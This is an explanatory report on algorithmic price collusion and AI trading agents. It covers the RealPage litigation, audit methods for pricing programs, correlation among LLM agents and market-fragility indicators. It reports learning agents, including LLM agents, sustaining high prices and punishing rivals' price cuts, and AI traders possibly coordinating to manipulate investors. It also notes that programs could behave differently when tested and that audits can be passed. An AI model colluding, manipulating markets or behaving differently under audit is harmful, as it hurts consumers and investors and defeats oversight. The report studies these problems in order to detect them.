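Comparing adopters with other stations would still be misleading if, for example, better managers were more likely to buy the software. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's support makes adoption easier, but it shouldn't depend on conditions at any one station. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15% on average. In markets where every station adopted, margins were almost 40% higher than in markets where none did.

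The average effect seems sensitive to how researchers identify adopters. An earlier version of the paper, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), used three markers instead of four, classified about 30% of stations as adopters and found an average increase of 9%. The larger effect in markets where both stations adopt seems less sensitive, and the earlier version estimated it at 38%, or 3.2 cents a litre.

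Better forecasting could also raise profits, but it should help a station whether or not its rival has the software. The 2021 version found no change in margins where only one of two stations adopted the software. Where both did, margins began to rise only about a year later, which is consistent with the programs needing time to learn. Stations in these markets also became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to follow an increase.

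This looks like the retaliation Calvano and colleagues saw after they forced a price cut, but ordinary price-matching would look similar, and Shell had introduced a price-matching policy in Germany in 2015. A brand might also have started aiming for higher margins at the same time as it changed how it set prices, which would weaken the method's central assumption. The researchers could not see whether neighbouring stations used the same software. Clark and Ershov recommend that authorities take a census of pricing software, which would separate the effect of a shared supplier from that of different programs reacting to each other. They also say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the companies in the study.

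### Rental software and the RealPage case

A supplier of pricing software for landlords may receive confidential data from many competitors. The supplier can then coordinate their prices even if the landlords never speak to each other.

According to *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026), a study by Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) links the use of common rental-pricing software, including products from the US company RealPage, to higher rents during economic recoveries. But software that recognises rising demand sooner would also raise rents in a recovery. A useful further check would compare neighbouring landlords who share a software supplier with neighbouring landlords who use different ones. If better forecasting alone explains the higher rents, and the software is equally good, the two groups should charge similar rents.

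Renters and others brought more than 20 lawsuits against RealPage in 2022 and 2023. The US Department of Justice sued the company in August 2024 and added six property managers in January 2025. Crowell's *DOJ Signals Increased Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Pricing in Willow Bridge Decision*, a law firm's account of the case, describes the central allegation that landlords gave RealPage confidential lease data, which its software used to recommend rents to them and their competitors. The government argued that this probably aligned the landlords' pricing and that it did not need to prove they had communicated directly. Announcing the suit, Attorney General Merrick Garland said that using software to share the information "does not immunize this scheme".

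North Carolina joined the federal suit with other states. Its attorney general alleged that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. A large share makes coordination more plausible but does not show how much the software raised rents. The suit concerned the flow of data, so the most relevant evidence was what data RealPage collected and how its software used it, rather than the level of rents.

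RealPage settled with the Justice Department without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to stop using confidential data from unaffiliated landlords to calculate rents. A pro-enforcement group criticised the settlement, but the government told the court that the settlement fully resolved the problem (Perlman, 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*). A federal judge in North Carolina approved it in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*).

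RealPage has since argued that this settlement also resolves the states' claims. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that the states have asked the court to reject that argument.

Landlords have settled too. Greystar, one of the largest, agreed to pay several states $7 million and stop using RealPage to set rents. The proposed settlement with another landlord, Willow Bridge, goes further and covers the company's own software, which could not use non-public data from other companies or even from other Willow Bridge properties.

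In October 2026 a federal judge in Tennessee gave final approval to about $360 million in settlements between renters and dozens of landlords (Monterose, 2026, *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*). A legal expert quoted in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) cautioned that this was "not the final word necessarily" on algorithmic pricing.

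None of these settlements required a court to decide how much of any rent increase the software caused, although the states' remaining claims could still raise that question. The law on shared pricing software is also unsettled. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, has revived claims against Atlantic City casino hotels that used a common pricing platform, and Crowell describes a growing split between that court and the Ninth Circuit.

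The case also offers little guidance on agents that learn separately. If two sellers' programs have learned to keep prices high by watching public prices, requiring the sellers to stop sharing confidential data would not help, because they share none.

### Auditing a seller's own records

Hartline, Long and Zhang propose a test that uses the records a pricing program produces as it runs. The auditor needs each price the seller charged, the quantity sold at that price, and the probability with which the program chose it. The auditor does not need the program's source code or rivals' records.

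The test asks whether the seller could have earned more by consistently replacing one of its prices with another. The researchers call the answer *calibrated regret*:

R = Σₚ max_q (1/T) Σₜ πₜ(p) × [(q − c) xₜ(q) − (p − c) xₜ(p)]

Here T is the number of rounds, c is the cost of a unit, πₜ(p) is the probability that the program charges p in round t, and xₜ(p) is the quantity it would sell at that price. For each price p, the auditor finds the replacement price q that would have raised profit the most, then sums the gains. A seller passes if the total is close to zero, because it was already responding about as well as it could to the market it faced.

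In the logit market, a seller at the joint-maximum price of 1.92 has a regret of about 0.07 per round, the extra profit it would have earned by charging 1.65 while its rival stayed at 1.92. At the competitive price of about 1.47, neither seller can gain by changing its price alone, so regret is zero.

An auditor can't observe what would have happened at prices the seller didn't charge, but can estimate it if the pricing program sometimes varies its price at random. Suppose the program charges 1.92 in 90% of rounds and 1.65 in a random 10%. Over 1,000 rounds, it charges 1.65 about 100 times and sells about 0.63 units each time, or 63 in total. Dividing 63 by the 10% probability gives an estimate of the units it would have sold by charging 1.65 in every round, which is 630. The auditor can estimate the gain from a lower price this way without knowing the rival's price or the demand formula.

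The test has to consider each price separately because sellers may know things about demand that the auditor doesn't. Suppose a hotel has no running costs and knows which nights will be busy. Half of nights are busy, and the hotel charges 100 on those and 60 on quiet ones.

| Room price | Profit on a busy night | Profit on a quiet night | Average at this fixed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 600 | 0 | 300 |
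| 80 | 640 | 0 | 320 |
| 60 | 540 | 300 | 420 |
| 50 | 450 | 350 | 400 |

The hotel earns an average of 450, more than any fixed price would bring in, so a test that compares it only with fixed prices would find no regret. But charging 80 instead of 100 would earn it 40 more on each busy night, and charging 50 instead of 60 would earn it 50 more on each quiet one. Its calibrated regret averages 45 per night. Hotels can still charge more on busy nights without failing a calibrated regret test, even if they all do so at once, because responding to shared information about demand isn't collusion.

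The original audit required a program to give every possible price some chance of being chosen. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) relaxed this rule. If a seller never charges a certain price, the auditor assumes the seller would have sold as much at that price as at the next lower price it did charge. A shop that charges 2.99 but never 3.00 can still pass, because the assumption adds at most a cent of profit per sale.

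If a seller has never tried a lower price, the auditor assumes that every buyer would have bought at a lower price. A seller in the logit market that has always charged the competitive price of 1.47 would fail the audit, because the auditor assumes it could have sold to everyone at 1.46 and earned 0.46 instead of 0.22. The researchers make sellers responsible for collecting data that show they are competing, and the 2024 paper describes how a good program can do so with little loss of profit.

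The amount of data required is a more serious obstacle. A seller might have five possible prices, none higher than 2, and a program that chooses each at least 10% of the time. Under the 2025 paper's formula, distinguishing regret of 0.03 from regret of 0.06 with 95% confidence would then take about 186 million rounds. If the seller changed its price every second, this would take almost six years.

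The formula gives a number of rounds that is certain to be enough, but fewer may be enough in practice. The researchers ran their simulations for one million rounds, and they suggest using the audit mainly in online markets with very frequent sales.

### What the audit can get wrong

A seller's true cost matters because a high price may be the best choice for a seller with high costs. The auditor often knows only a range of possible costs, and the test passes a seller if any of them would make its regret low. The table shows the regret of a seller in the logit market when both sellers charge 1.92 and the true cost is 1.00.

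| Cost the auditor assumes | Regret per round |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 1.20 | 0.03 |
| 1.53 | 0 |

If the auditor can't rule out a cost of 1.53, sellers charging the joint-maximum price will pass the test, because competing sellers with higher costs could have the same prices and sales.

Hartline and colleagues found the same problem with programs that had learned to charge high prices. Two Q-learning agents with costs of 0.10 and 0.20 usually settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the most profitable competitive outcome. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30. An auditor using a threshold of 0.006 would flag the seller if the auditor knew the true cost, but would pass the seller if the auditor considered a cost of 0.30 plausible. The program had used the true cost, so no one had tried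 to deceive the auditor.

An auditor can narrow the range by examining invoices or the costs of similar companies. Software suppliers could also record the costs that sellers enter into their programs, although sellers might enter false ones. The audit also assumes a constant cost, but the cost of petrol, for example, changes all the time.

Some innocent sellers would fail even if the auditor knew their costs. A new shop may charge low prices to attract customers who will return later, which looks like a mistake if the auditor counts only the current round. A price leader may charge more than its best response to rivals' current prices because it expects them to follow. A badly designed program may not have found a better price, as happened with the UCB agents that Bichler and colleagues tested. Hartline and colleagues consider this last case a minor problem, since better programs are easy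 to obtain. But a regulator that wants to prove collusion, and not just enforce a standard for pricing software, would have to rule out these explanations.

The auditor also has to examine every seller, because one seller can lead a rival's program to charge high prices even though the rival has almost no regret. The seller that does this will show regret itself. If all sellers have almost no calibrated regret at their true costs, their prices must be close to a competitive outcome.

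### Querying a frozen pricing program

An auditor with a working copy of a pricing program can test how it reacts to a price cut, even if the sales records contain no such cut. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities test programs in simulated markets before companies use them, to flag those that punish price cuts. Calvano and colleagues forced a price cut in their experiments, and this proposal would extend that test to commercial software.

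Hartline, Long and Zhang point out that an auditor can test a program in only a small share of the situations it might face. They cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal to show that a company could hide bad behaviour during a test.

Eschenbaum and Meylahn propose a more systematic check. The auditor freezes both sellers' programs so that they stop learning, then works out what each would charge after every possible pair of prices. Each pair becomes a point on a graph, with an arrow to the pair that would follow it. Following the arrows from any point eventually leads to an end state, which is either one pair that repeats or a cycle of several pairs.

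With three possible prices per seller, the graph has nine points. In a simple competitive market, both sellers charge the low price whatever happened before, so all nine arrows lead straight to the low-price pair. In a simple collusive market, any departure from the high price leads to one round of low prices as punishment, and then both sellers return to the high price.

| Feature of the graph | Competitive | Collusive |
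|---|---|---|
| Arrows that lead directly to the end state, including its own | 9 | 2 |
| Starting points whose path passes through the busiest other point | 1 | 8 |
| Average number of steps to the end state | 0.89 | 1.67 |

The punishment is the busiest point in the collusive graph. The auditor can recognise this shape without knowing costs, demand or even which prices are high.

The researchers first checked these measures on all 101 stable pairs of strategies in the three-price market. They then trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learning agents with 15 possible prices each, varying how much the agents valued future profit. The collusion index had a correlation of 0.67 with the number of paths through the busiest point, −0.67 with the number of arrows into the end state, and 0.57 with the average number of steps.

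With a correlation of 0.67, the measure accounts for about 45% of the variation in the index, so many individual pairs would look more or less collusive than they are. The correlation for the busiest point rose to 0.73 among the agents that valued future profit most. It was only 0.06 among those that valued future profit least, because hardly any of them kept prices high.

The busiest-point measure also worked with another learning algorithm, with a correlation of 0.66. The researchers then paired agents that had trained with different partners. These pairs had an average collusion index of 0.14, compared with 0.65 for agents that had trained together. Across both groups, the correlation was 0.69 for the busiest point but fell to 0.18 for the number of steps.

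Eschenbaum and Meylahn have not set a threshold above which a graph counts as suspicious, so the method has no known false-positive rate. They stress that a suspicious graph doesn't establish collusion. It can't show that prices are high, that anyone made an agreement or that buyers were harmed. A bottleneck might come from an operational rule or from an arbitrary response to a situation the program rarely met in training. An automatic price-matching rule might create paths that look like punishment. The auditor would have to check the prices at the end state and find out why the program responds as it does.

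The method can also miss collusion. If sellers punish a price cut by competing forever, the graph splits into separate parts, and the high-price part may be the smaller one. The measures cover only the largest part, so the sellers then appear to compete. In the three-price market, 27 of the 28 strategy pairs that the researchers classified as competitive contained a high-price arrangement that the measures missed in this way. The trained agents rarely learned such strategies.

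The number of questions grows quickly with the number of sellers and the length of their memory. With 15 possible prices, two sellers that remember one round require 225 price combinations, and three sellers that remember two rounds require more than 11 million. The method also assumes that a program always gives the same answer in the same situation.

LLM agents may choose prices at random, as Bichler and colleagues' summary agents did, or respond to notes they have written for themselves. An auditor would therefore have to ask the same question many times and include the notes in each situation. Even then, the graph might not reveal high prices that don't rely on punishment, like those of Lee's Gemini and Claude agents, which seldom responded to an undercut with a lower price.

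### Testing whether companies coordinated their settings

Companies also choose how their programs learn, and they might coordinate those choices instead of their prices. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that very high prices between learning programs require such coordination. It models the choice of settings as a game between two companies that use Q-learning, in which each company chooses how fast its program learns, how often it experiments and how much weight it gives future profit.

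The researchers tried 1,000 combinations of settings for each company, which made a million pairs, and ran every pair 40 times. Each company's choice was the best response to the other's in only one pair. Both programs in that pair experimented in about 28% of rounds, and their prices were erratic but only slightly above the competitive level. The pairs with the highest joint profits had very different settings, which at least one company, acting alone, would have wanted to change.

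Carissimo and colleagues use this result to derive a test that needs only the two sellers' prices. If the prices are erratic, similar for both sellers and close to the bottom of the range, an investigator accepts that the companies may have chosen their settings independently. Otherwise, the investigator rejects that possibility. To decide, the investigator would compare the actual prices with simulated ones, using a standard statistical test of whether two sets of numbers follow the same distribution.

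Failing the test is weak evidence of coordination, because two companies that steadily charged the competitive price would also fail. Companies with different costs would fail if their prices differed, and companies that had not found the best settings or did not use Q-learning might fail too. A company that trains its program in a simulated market before using it may also have good reason to stop experimenting afterwards, which makes its prices steadier.

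The researchers acknowledge that their two-seller market is unlikely to exist in practice and that nobody outside the companies knows which programs they use. An authority with investigative powers could ask the companies directly. Contracts, internal messages and a software supplier's default settings would show who chose the settings and why, which nobody can tell from prices alone.

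## Measuring how alike trading agents act and how fragile the market becomes

A trading agent can follow sensible rules and still help destabilise a market if many other agents behave the same way. Suppose a fund's agent sells some of its shares whenever prices become more volatile, to protect clients from large losses. If a hundred funds use such agents, the agents all sell at once when volatility rises. Their selling pushes prices down and makes the market more volatile, so they sell again.

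The risk from traders acting alike is older than AI. Kohli (2026) notes in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* that when share prices crashed in October 1987, investors had $60–90 billion managed under formulas that sold shares as prices fell. Chatbots could now give millions of small investors similar advice at once.

### How small correlations add up

Suppose each of N agents places a net order every day, meaning its purchases minus its sales. Each agent's orders have variance v, and r is the average correlation between two agents' orders. The variance of all the orders added together is:

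variance of total orders = N × v × [1 + (N − 1)r]

If the agents act independently, the correlation r is zero and many of their orders cancel out. With 100 agents and an r of only 0.05, the variance of total orders is 5.95 times as large as with independent agents. Typical swings in total orders, which are the square root of the variance, are 2.4 times as large.

| Correlation between two agents | Swings with 10 agents | With 100 agents | With 1,000 agents |
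|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1.04 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| 0.05 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 7.1 |
| 0.20 | 1.7 | 4.6 | 14.2 |

A correlation of 0.05 between two agents is almost impossible to notice, because one agent's orders would explain only 0.25% of the variance in the other's. It matters in a group of 100 agents because they form 4,950 pairs.

As with users in the same city, dividing N by the term in square brackets gives the effective number of independent agents, which is about 17 here. Adding more agents with the same correlation could never raise that number above 20.

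Testing agents one at a time can't detect whether they act alike. If two agents each buy on half of all days and sell on the others, those rates don't show whether they buy on the same days. An auditor has to compare the agents or look at their combined orders.

### Estimating similarity from totals

A monitor who knows how much each agent's orders usually vary can work backwards from the total:

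r = [variance of total orders / (N × v) − 1] / (N − 1)

If the orders of 100 agents each have a variance of 1 and their total has a variance of 595, the average correlation between agents is (595/100 − 1) / 99, or 0.05. Real agents differ in size, so Kohli's version of the method divides each agent's orders by their own standard deviation before adding them up. With a year of data (250 trading days), the estimate would fall between about 0.04 and 0.06 if one day's orders don't depend on the previous day's.

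An average correlation can hide a group of agents that act alike. If 23 agents placed identical orders and the other 77 acted independently, the average correlation would also be about 0.05. Calculating separate totals for agents that share a model or a software supplier would help find such a group.

The similarity between agents' orders can also change when markets are under stress. In the data Kohli used, which cover 20 large US companies from 1990 to 2022, the average correlation between two companies' share prices was 0.18 on calm days and 0.48 on turbulent ones. If agents' orders follow the same pattern, an estimate from a calm year will be too low for turbulent days, so a monitor should calculate the similarity on those days separately.

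Agents also trade alike because they react to the same news. An interest-rate cut might lead most of them to buy, whatever models they use. Residual correlation leaves out these shared reactions, so it is better for detecting a shared model. But ordinary correlation determines how much their total orders swing, and prices respond to orders regardless of their cause.

Trading platforms can calculate the total without showing anyone their clients' trades. In one common form of *secure aggregation*, each platform disguises its figure by adding a random number, and the random numbers add up to zero. Suppose three platforms have totals of 40, −10 and 25, and add 300, −120 and −180, so they report 340, −130 and −155. A supervisor who adds these up gets the correct total, 55, but can't work out any platform's figure.

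Kohli's proposal also adds random noise to the total so that nobody can tell whether it includes a particular client. In simulations with 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting tested, the noise changed the estimated number of independent agents by only 0.2%. It had a larger effect on a rule that limited agents' trading whenever the daily total was too high, triggering the limit on an additional 23% of all days. With a million clients, the noise didn't trigger the limit on any additional days.

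### How similarly LLM agents bid

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested LLM agents directly in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*. They gave each of 20 models from 19 developers three different sets of instructions, which made 60 agents. The agents bid on invented orders in auctions where the highest bidder won and paid its own bid. They played 200 rounds at each of five settings of *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words.

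The researchers then removed the part of each bid that the order's features could explain. The simplest version of this adjustment used two of the six features, and the strictest used all six and their interactions.

| Temperature | Same model, simplest adjustment | Same model, strictest adjustment | 95% interval, strictest | Different models, strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.147 | 0.070 | −0.025 to 0.154 | 0.006 |
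| 0.3 | 0.110 | 0.053 | 0.030 to 0.078 | 0.0001 |
| 0.6 | 0.066 | 0.009 | −0.025 to 0.031 | 0.002 |
| 1.0 | 0.028 | −0.008 | −0.032 to 0.014 | 0.001 |
| 1.4 | 0.028 | −0.004 | −0.024 to 0.015 | −0.001 |

At a temperature of 0.3, agents built on the same model placed slightly correlated bids even when their instructions differed, while agents built on different models did not. About half of the correlation measured with the simplest adjustment came from features that the adjustment left out. A monitor with incomplete public data would therefore overestimate how much a shared model matters.

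The link appeared to weaken as temperature rose. Randomly shuffling the temperature labels rarely produced so steep a decline (p = 0.002). But under the strictest adjustment, the correlation was clearly above zero at only one of the five temperatures. It also ranged from −0.05 to 0.17 across developers, so a shared model does not always make agents bid alike.

If a hundred agents on one model had a correlation of 0.053, the variance of their total orders would be about 6.2 times that of independent agents. Dividing the same agents equally among ten unrelated models would reduce this to about 1.5 times, so using a variety of models looks like a good safeguard.

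Using different models may protect a trading market much less than these auction results imply, because trading agents forecast prices as well as decide how to act on their forecasts. Xu and colleagues cite research by Spiro in which the forecasting errors of independently developed models had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.78. They suggest that competent models approach the same right answer when they forecast, whereas an auction has no single right bid.

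### Why similar bids set off false alarms

A regulator needs to know how high residual correlation is among ordinary competitors before it can treat a high value as suspicious. Xu and colleagues measured this in auctions on Ethereum, a blockchain on which companies called builders assemble blocks of transactions and bid to have them added. The data covered 24 days, 39 bidders and 77,684 bids.

Many pairs of bidders moved closely together. One operator often bids under several names, which is lawful, so the researchers removed the pairs they could trace to a common operator. To flag no more than 5% of the remaining pairs, a test would have needed a threshold of 0.81. Removing pairs that submitted their bids at nearly the same time lowered the threshold to 0.50, but some of those pairs may have been real competitors.

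Collecting more data would not solve the problem. With thirty times as many auctions for the same 55 pairs, the correlation expected from chance alone fell from 0.153 to 0.028. The 95th percentile of the pairs' correlations barely changed, from 0.910 to 0.893, because the bidders in the most similar pairs really did act alike.

A correlation of 0.053 between two agents would go unnoticed in such a market. The comparison is rough, because these builders don't use LLMs to bid and ordinary trading agents might be less alike. A regulator would have to measure the normal level of correlation in each market it supervises.

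Xu and colleagues also question whether audits of a single seller's regret, like the one Hartline and colleagues propose, could identify this kind of dependence. Their argument assumes that ordinary bids already contain a good deal of unprofitable noise, which they consider plausible but have not proved.

### Counting independent decision-makers

Xu and colleagues found no statistic that could separate a conspiracy from one company with several names, so they propose counting a market's independent decision-makers. They tried this on one day of Ethereum data, using the concentration index introduced earlier for creators and defining each bidder's share as how often it held the highest bid.

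| How bidders are grouped | Groups | Concentration index | Equivalent number of equal bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each name separately | 40 | 0.066 | 15 |
| By known operator | 23 | 0.228 | 4.4 |
| By known operator and similar bidding | 20 | 0.278 | 3.6 |

A market with 40 named bidders was therefore about as concentrated as one with four equal competitors. Unlike an accusation of collusion, this finding doesn't require evidence of what the bidders intended.

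Correlation can help identify which names share an operator. In one test, 96% of the pairs known to share an operator had a correlation of at least 0.80, as did about 5% of other pairs. But the test included only 24 known pairs, from six operators. Correlation is also unreliable without ownership records. Grouping at a threshold of 0.90 split one operator's five names into separate groups and merged two operators that the records list as different companies.

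To apply the method to LLM agents, a regulator would have to know which model each agent runs on. Even with this information, the method could miss a common cause of selling, because agents on different models may have the same risk limits.

### Why automated advisers sell together

Kohli's simulation compares the effects of shared models and shared rules. Its agents advise clients on 20 stocks. Each agent forms a view of the market, chooses a portfolio, checks it against risk limits and trades. Half of the agents sell when markets become too volatile, and 30% halve a client's investments after a 15% loss. Clients also consult their agents more often after large price moves. The simulation uses real returns from 1990 to 2022 for price movements that the agents don't cause.

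The main measure is how far the agents' own trading pushes share prices down in the worst 1% of five-day periods. This drop was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5%, and 2.16% when they managed 15%.

The agents' views were very similar. In September 2026, one company accounted for 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use. From that share and measured similarities between models, Kohli estimates that the agents' views would be only as varied as those of two independent investors, no matter how many agents there were. If use were split evenly among a very large number of suppliers, the equivalent would rise only to 3.5 independent investors.

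Yet these shared views did not increase market-wide selling. An agent that prefers one stock usually sells another to buy it, so the money stays in the market. But risk limits lead many agents to move money out of shares at the same time. Agents that checked their limits daily and traded immediately caused 1.5 to 1.9 times as much loss as automated advisers with the same views that reviewed clients monthly on different days. The uncertainty is large. For agents managing 5% of the market, the ratio was 1.82 ± 0.79.

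Shared models did matter when one of them failed. A false, pessimistic signal lowered prices by 1.05% when it reached only the agents using the largest chatbot supplier, compared with 0.19% when it reached only those using one of ten equal suppliers. When it reached every supplier's agents, prices fell 1.2–1.3% regardless of the number of suppliers. Shared views also caused larger price swings in individual stocks.

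A supervisor watching the market's overall volatility would have noticed almost no change, because most of the extra risk came in short, steep falls. Annual volatility was 19.5% without the agents and 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market. When Kohli replayed the 2020 crash with agents managing 10% of the market, the fall was 8.6 percentage points deeper. In the slower decline of 2008, it was 1.5 points shallower because the agents sold early and started buying again before prices reached their lowest point.

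### Which figures warned of large losses

Kohli also tested which measurements a supervisor could use to predict losses. The simulation created 240 markets with different agents, rules and trading conditions. Kohli calculated each measurement from the first half of a market's history and used it to predict losses in the second half. The table shows how well each measurement predicted losses in 80 markets kept aside for the test.

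| Measurement | Variation in losses predicted |
|---|---|
| Fragility index | 56% |
| Variability of agents' total orders | 35% |
| Agents' share of the market | 23% |
| Correlation of agents' views | 12% |
| Correlation of agents' orders | 1% |
| Concentration of model suppliers | none |

The correlation of orders did badly because it doesn't account for their size. Two markets can have the same correlation even if agents place 1% of all orders in one and 30% in the other. Correlation helps explain why total orders swing, but the damage also depends on how large the swings are and how easily the market absorbs them.

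The *fragility index* includes both:

fragility index = price impact × daily volatility × √(variability of total orders) / (1 − κ)

Price impact describes how strongly prices react to orders, and variability is the standard deviation of the agents' total orders as a share of daily trading. Because of the square root, quadrupling variability only doubles the index. The last term, κ, measures feedback. If a 1% fall leads agents to sell enough to lower prices by another 0.2%, κ is 0.2, and repeated rounds of selling turn the 1% fall into 1% / (1 − 0.2), or 1.25%. With κ at 0.95, the same fall would grow to 20%.

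κ was usually small in these markets, and the index predicted losses equally well without it, so a supervisor could start by leaving it out. The predictions were still imprecise, with an average error of 0.39 percentage points when the typical loss was 0.87%. The index has also never been tested in a real market, where its relationship to losses might be different.

### Which remedies reduced the selling

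To compare remedies, Kohli ran the same simulated markets with and without each one, with agents managing 5% of the market.

| Change | Effect on the worst losses | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal model suppliers instead of a dominant one | 0% | ±5 points |
| Much more personalised views | +6% | ±3 |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% | ±6 |
| Different risk-limit settings for different clients | −52% | ±6 |
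| Temporary cap on agents' trading | −35% | ±4 |
| The last three together | −63% | ±4 |

The cap limited agents to 10% of a day's normal trading once their total orders passed 20%. On its own, it applied on 15% of days, which would be a serious restriction, but combined with the other two changes it applied on fewer than 1%. The three changes together had no measurable cost to clients.

The best change depended on the rule that caused the selling. Varying the settings reduced losses by 65% when every agent reacted to volatility. When every agent reacted to its client's losses, the reduction was only 8%, which could have been chance, and spreading out trades worked better, with a 34% reduction. A supervisor therefore needs to know which rules agents follow as well as how much they trade.

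Making agents more random can do harm. When Kohli added large random differences to agents' views, they traded about ten times as much, clients paid for the extra trades, and the worst losses rose by 12%. Higher temperatures seemed to make bids less alike in the auction experiment, but they might do similar harm if they also made trading agents change their views more often.

The combined remedy worked about as well under 14 other sets of assumptions, but all were tested in the same simulation. Kohli gave most agents rules that made them sell together, so the finding that such rules drive market-wide selling partly reflects the model's design. The agents are simple programs that imitate LLMs, and no other investors step in to buy when prices fall. In a real market, bargain hunters could soften a crash, and market makers could make it worse by leaving.

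### Agents that do well while the market does badly

The stress an agent suffers can be a poor guide to the stress it causes. In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026) trained three types of agent on nearly two years of hourly prices for three cryptocurrencies. They rewarded an *arbitrageur* for steady returns, a *manipulator* for frequent trading and a *herd-follower* for moving with recent price trends.

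The researchers counted an hour as stressful for an agent if the agent lost more than 2% in that hour. Herd-followers had the most episodes of stress, but the shortest ones. Manipulators had the fewest and longest, and arbitrageurs had the steadiest returns relative to risk. These results come from one training run of each version and from reading charts by eye. The researchers trained each agent separately on fixed prices, so no agent could affect the market or another agent.

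A mathematical follow-up, *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026), adds those effects and reaches a different conclusion about herd-followers. Each can sell half of a full position per period, so its own stress never lasts longer than two periods. But herd-followers make stress in the whole market last longer, and an operator can't detect this by measuring their individual results.

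Arbitrageurs can cause trouble too. The follow-up finds that they stabilise a market only if something else, such as *market makers* (traders who continuously offer to buy and sell), pushes prices back towards normal. It also predicts that market makers will leave suddenly once too much money follows trends, and return only once that amount is well below the level at which they left. Supervisors would therefore have a harder task if they waited for market makers to leave before acting.

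Agents that plan ahead may add a different danger. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes new work by Dou and Goldstein, whose earlier simulations with Ji showed trading agents learning to hold back together. The new work concerns well-informed AI traders that could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. A market could then become fragile even though its most influential agents behave quite differently from most other traders. A monitor would need to track how much trading follows trends as well as how similar the agents are.

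### Watching the market itself

Market data can show growing fragility even if nobody knows which agents are trading. Five indicators cover different parts of the problem.

| Indicator | What it measures | A harmless reason for it to change |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | The quantity on offer near the current price | Traders are waiting for an announcement |
| Spread | The gap between the best buying and selling prices | The asset trades less during holidays |
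| Crowding | How far agents hold or trade the same assets | Many funds follow the same share index |
| Cancellations | Orders that traders withdraw for each completed trade | Market makers are updating their prices |
| Recovery time | How long depth and prices take to return to normal | News has permanently changed an asset's value |

Depth is the most direct measure of how much selling a market can absorb. If buyers want 20,000 shares within 1% of the current price, an order to sell 10,000 moves the price by less than 1%, but the same order moves it much further if they want only 2,000. Falling depth is especially worrying when agents' total orders are becoming more variable, because each problem makes the other worse.

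Recovery time needs to be compared with the market's own past. In the cryptocurrency data that Aldridge and colleagues used, runs of hourly falls of more than 2% lasted 1.09 to 1.13 hours on average, compared with the 1.02 to 1.04 hours expected if each hour had been independent. Some persistence is therefore normal, and only an increase would suggest that agents were prolonging the stress. Aldridge and colleagues recommend watching for unusual turnover and repeated buying and selling, and suggest that exchanges could charge higher fees to traders who cancel many orders.

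The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 shows how some of these indicators behave in a real emergency. The two US market regulators reconstructed it in a joint report later that year. At 2:32 p.m. a large investor began selling about $4.1 billion of futures contracts that track the value of US shares. Its program aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

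High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and rapidly resold them, often to each other. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised volume while real buyers were disappearing. The investor's program used volume as a proxy for how much the market could absorb, so it sold faster.

Market depth gave a much better picture. The value of buy orders for these contracts fell to less than 1% of its level that morning. The exchange's automatic safeguards then paused trading in them for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. Anyone who checked only closing prices would have missed most of the crash.

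Order cancellations may have mattered too. US prosecutors later accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash with large orders that he intended to cancel. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to fraud and *spoofing*, the offence of placing such orders. A high cancellation rate alone would not have been enough to identify him, because honest high-frequency traders also cancel most of their orders.

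Researchers disagree about whether any indicator could have given an early warning. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara proposed one based on imbalances between buying and selling, and reported that it was unusually high before the crash. Andersen and Bondarenko found that it peaked only after the crash and mostly reflected trading volume. One crash isn't enough to show how well an indicator works, because judging it also requires counting the false alarms it would have raised on ordinary days.

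### What central bankers have warned about

In May 2024, Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England committee that monitors financial stability, argued in *Monsters in the deep?* that trading agents based on neural networks could make markets more efficient in good times but also brittle and highly correlated. People can process only so much information, so they reach different conclusions, which helps keep markets diverse. If AI removed that limit and everyone agreed on the best design, investors would have little reason to pay for alternatives.

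Hall accepted that AI traders might turn out as varied as human ones, and said he was describing future risks. In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time, according to Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. He named herding as something to monitor.

By the following spring, the Bank was running its own simulations. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank rejected lawmakers' criticism of a "wait-and-see" approach. In her speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said it was working with other central banks to find out which features of agents cause herding. She also raised the possibility of a kill switch that would limit or stop trading across a whole market.

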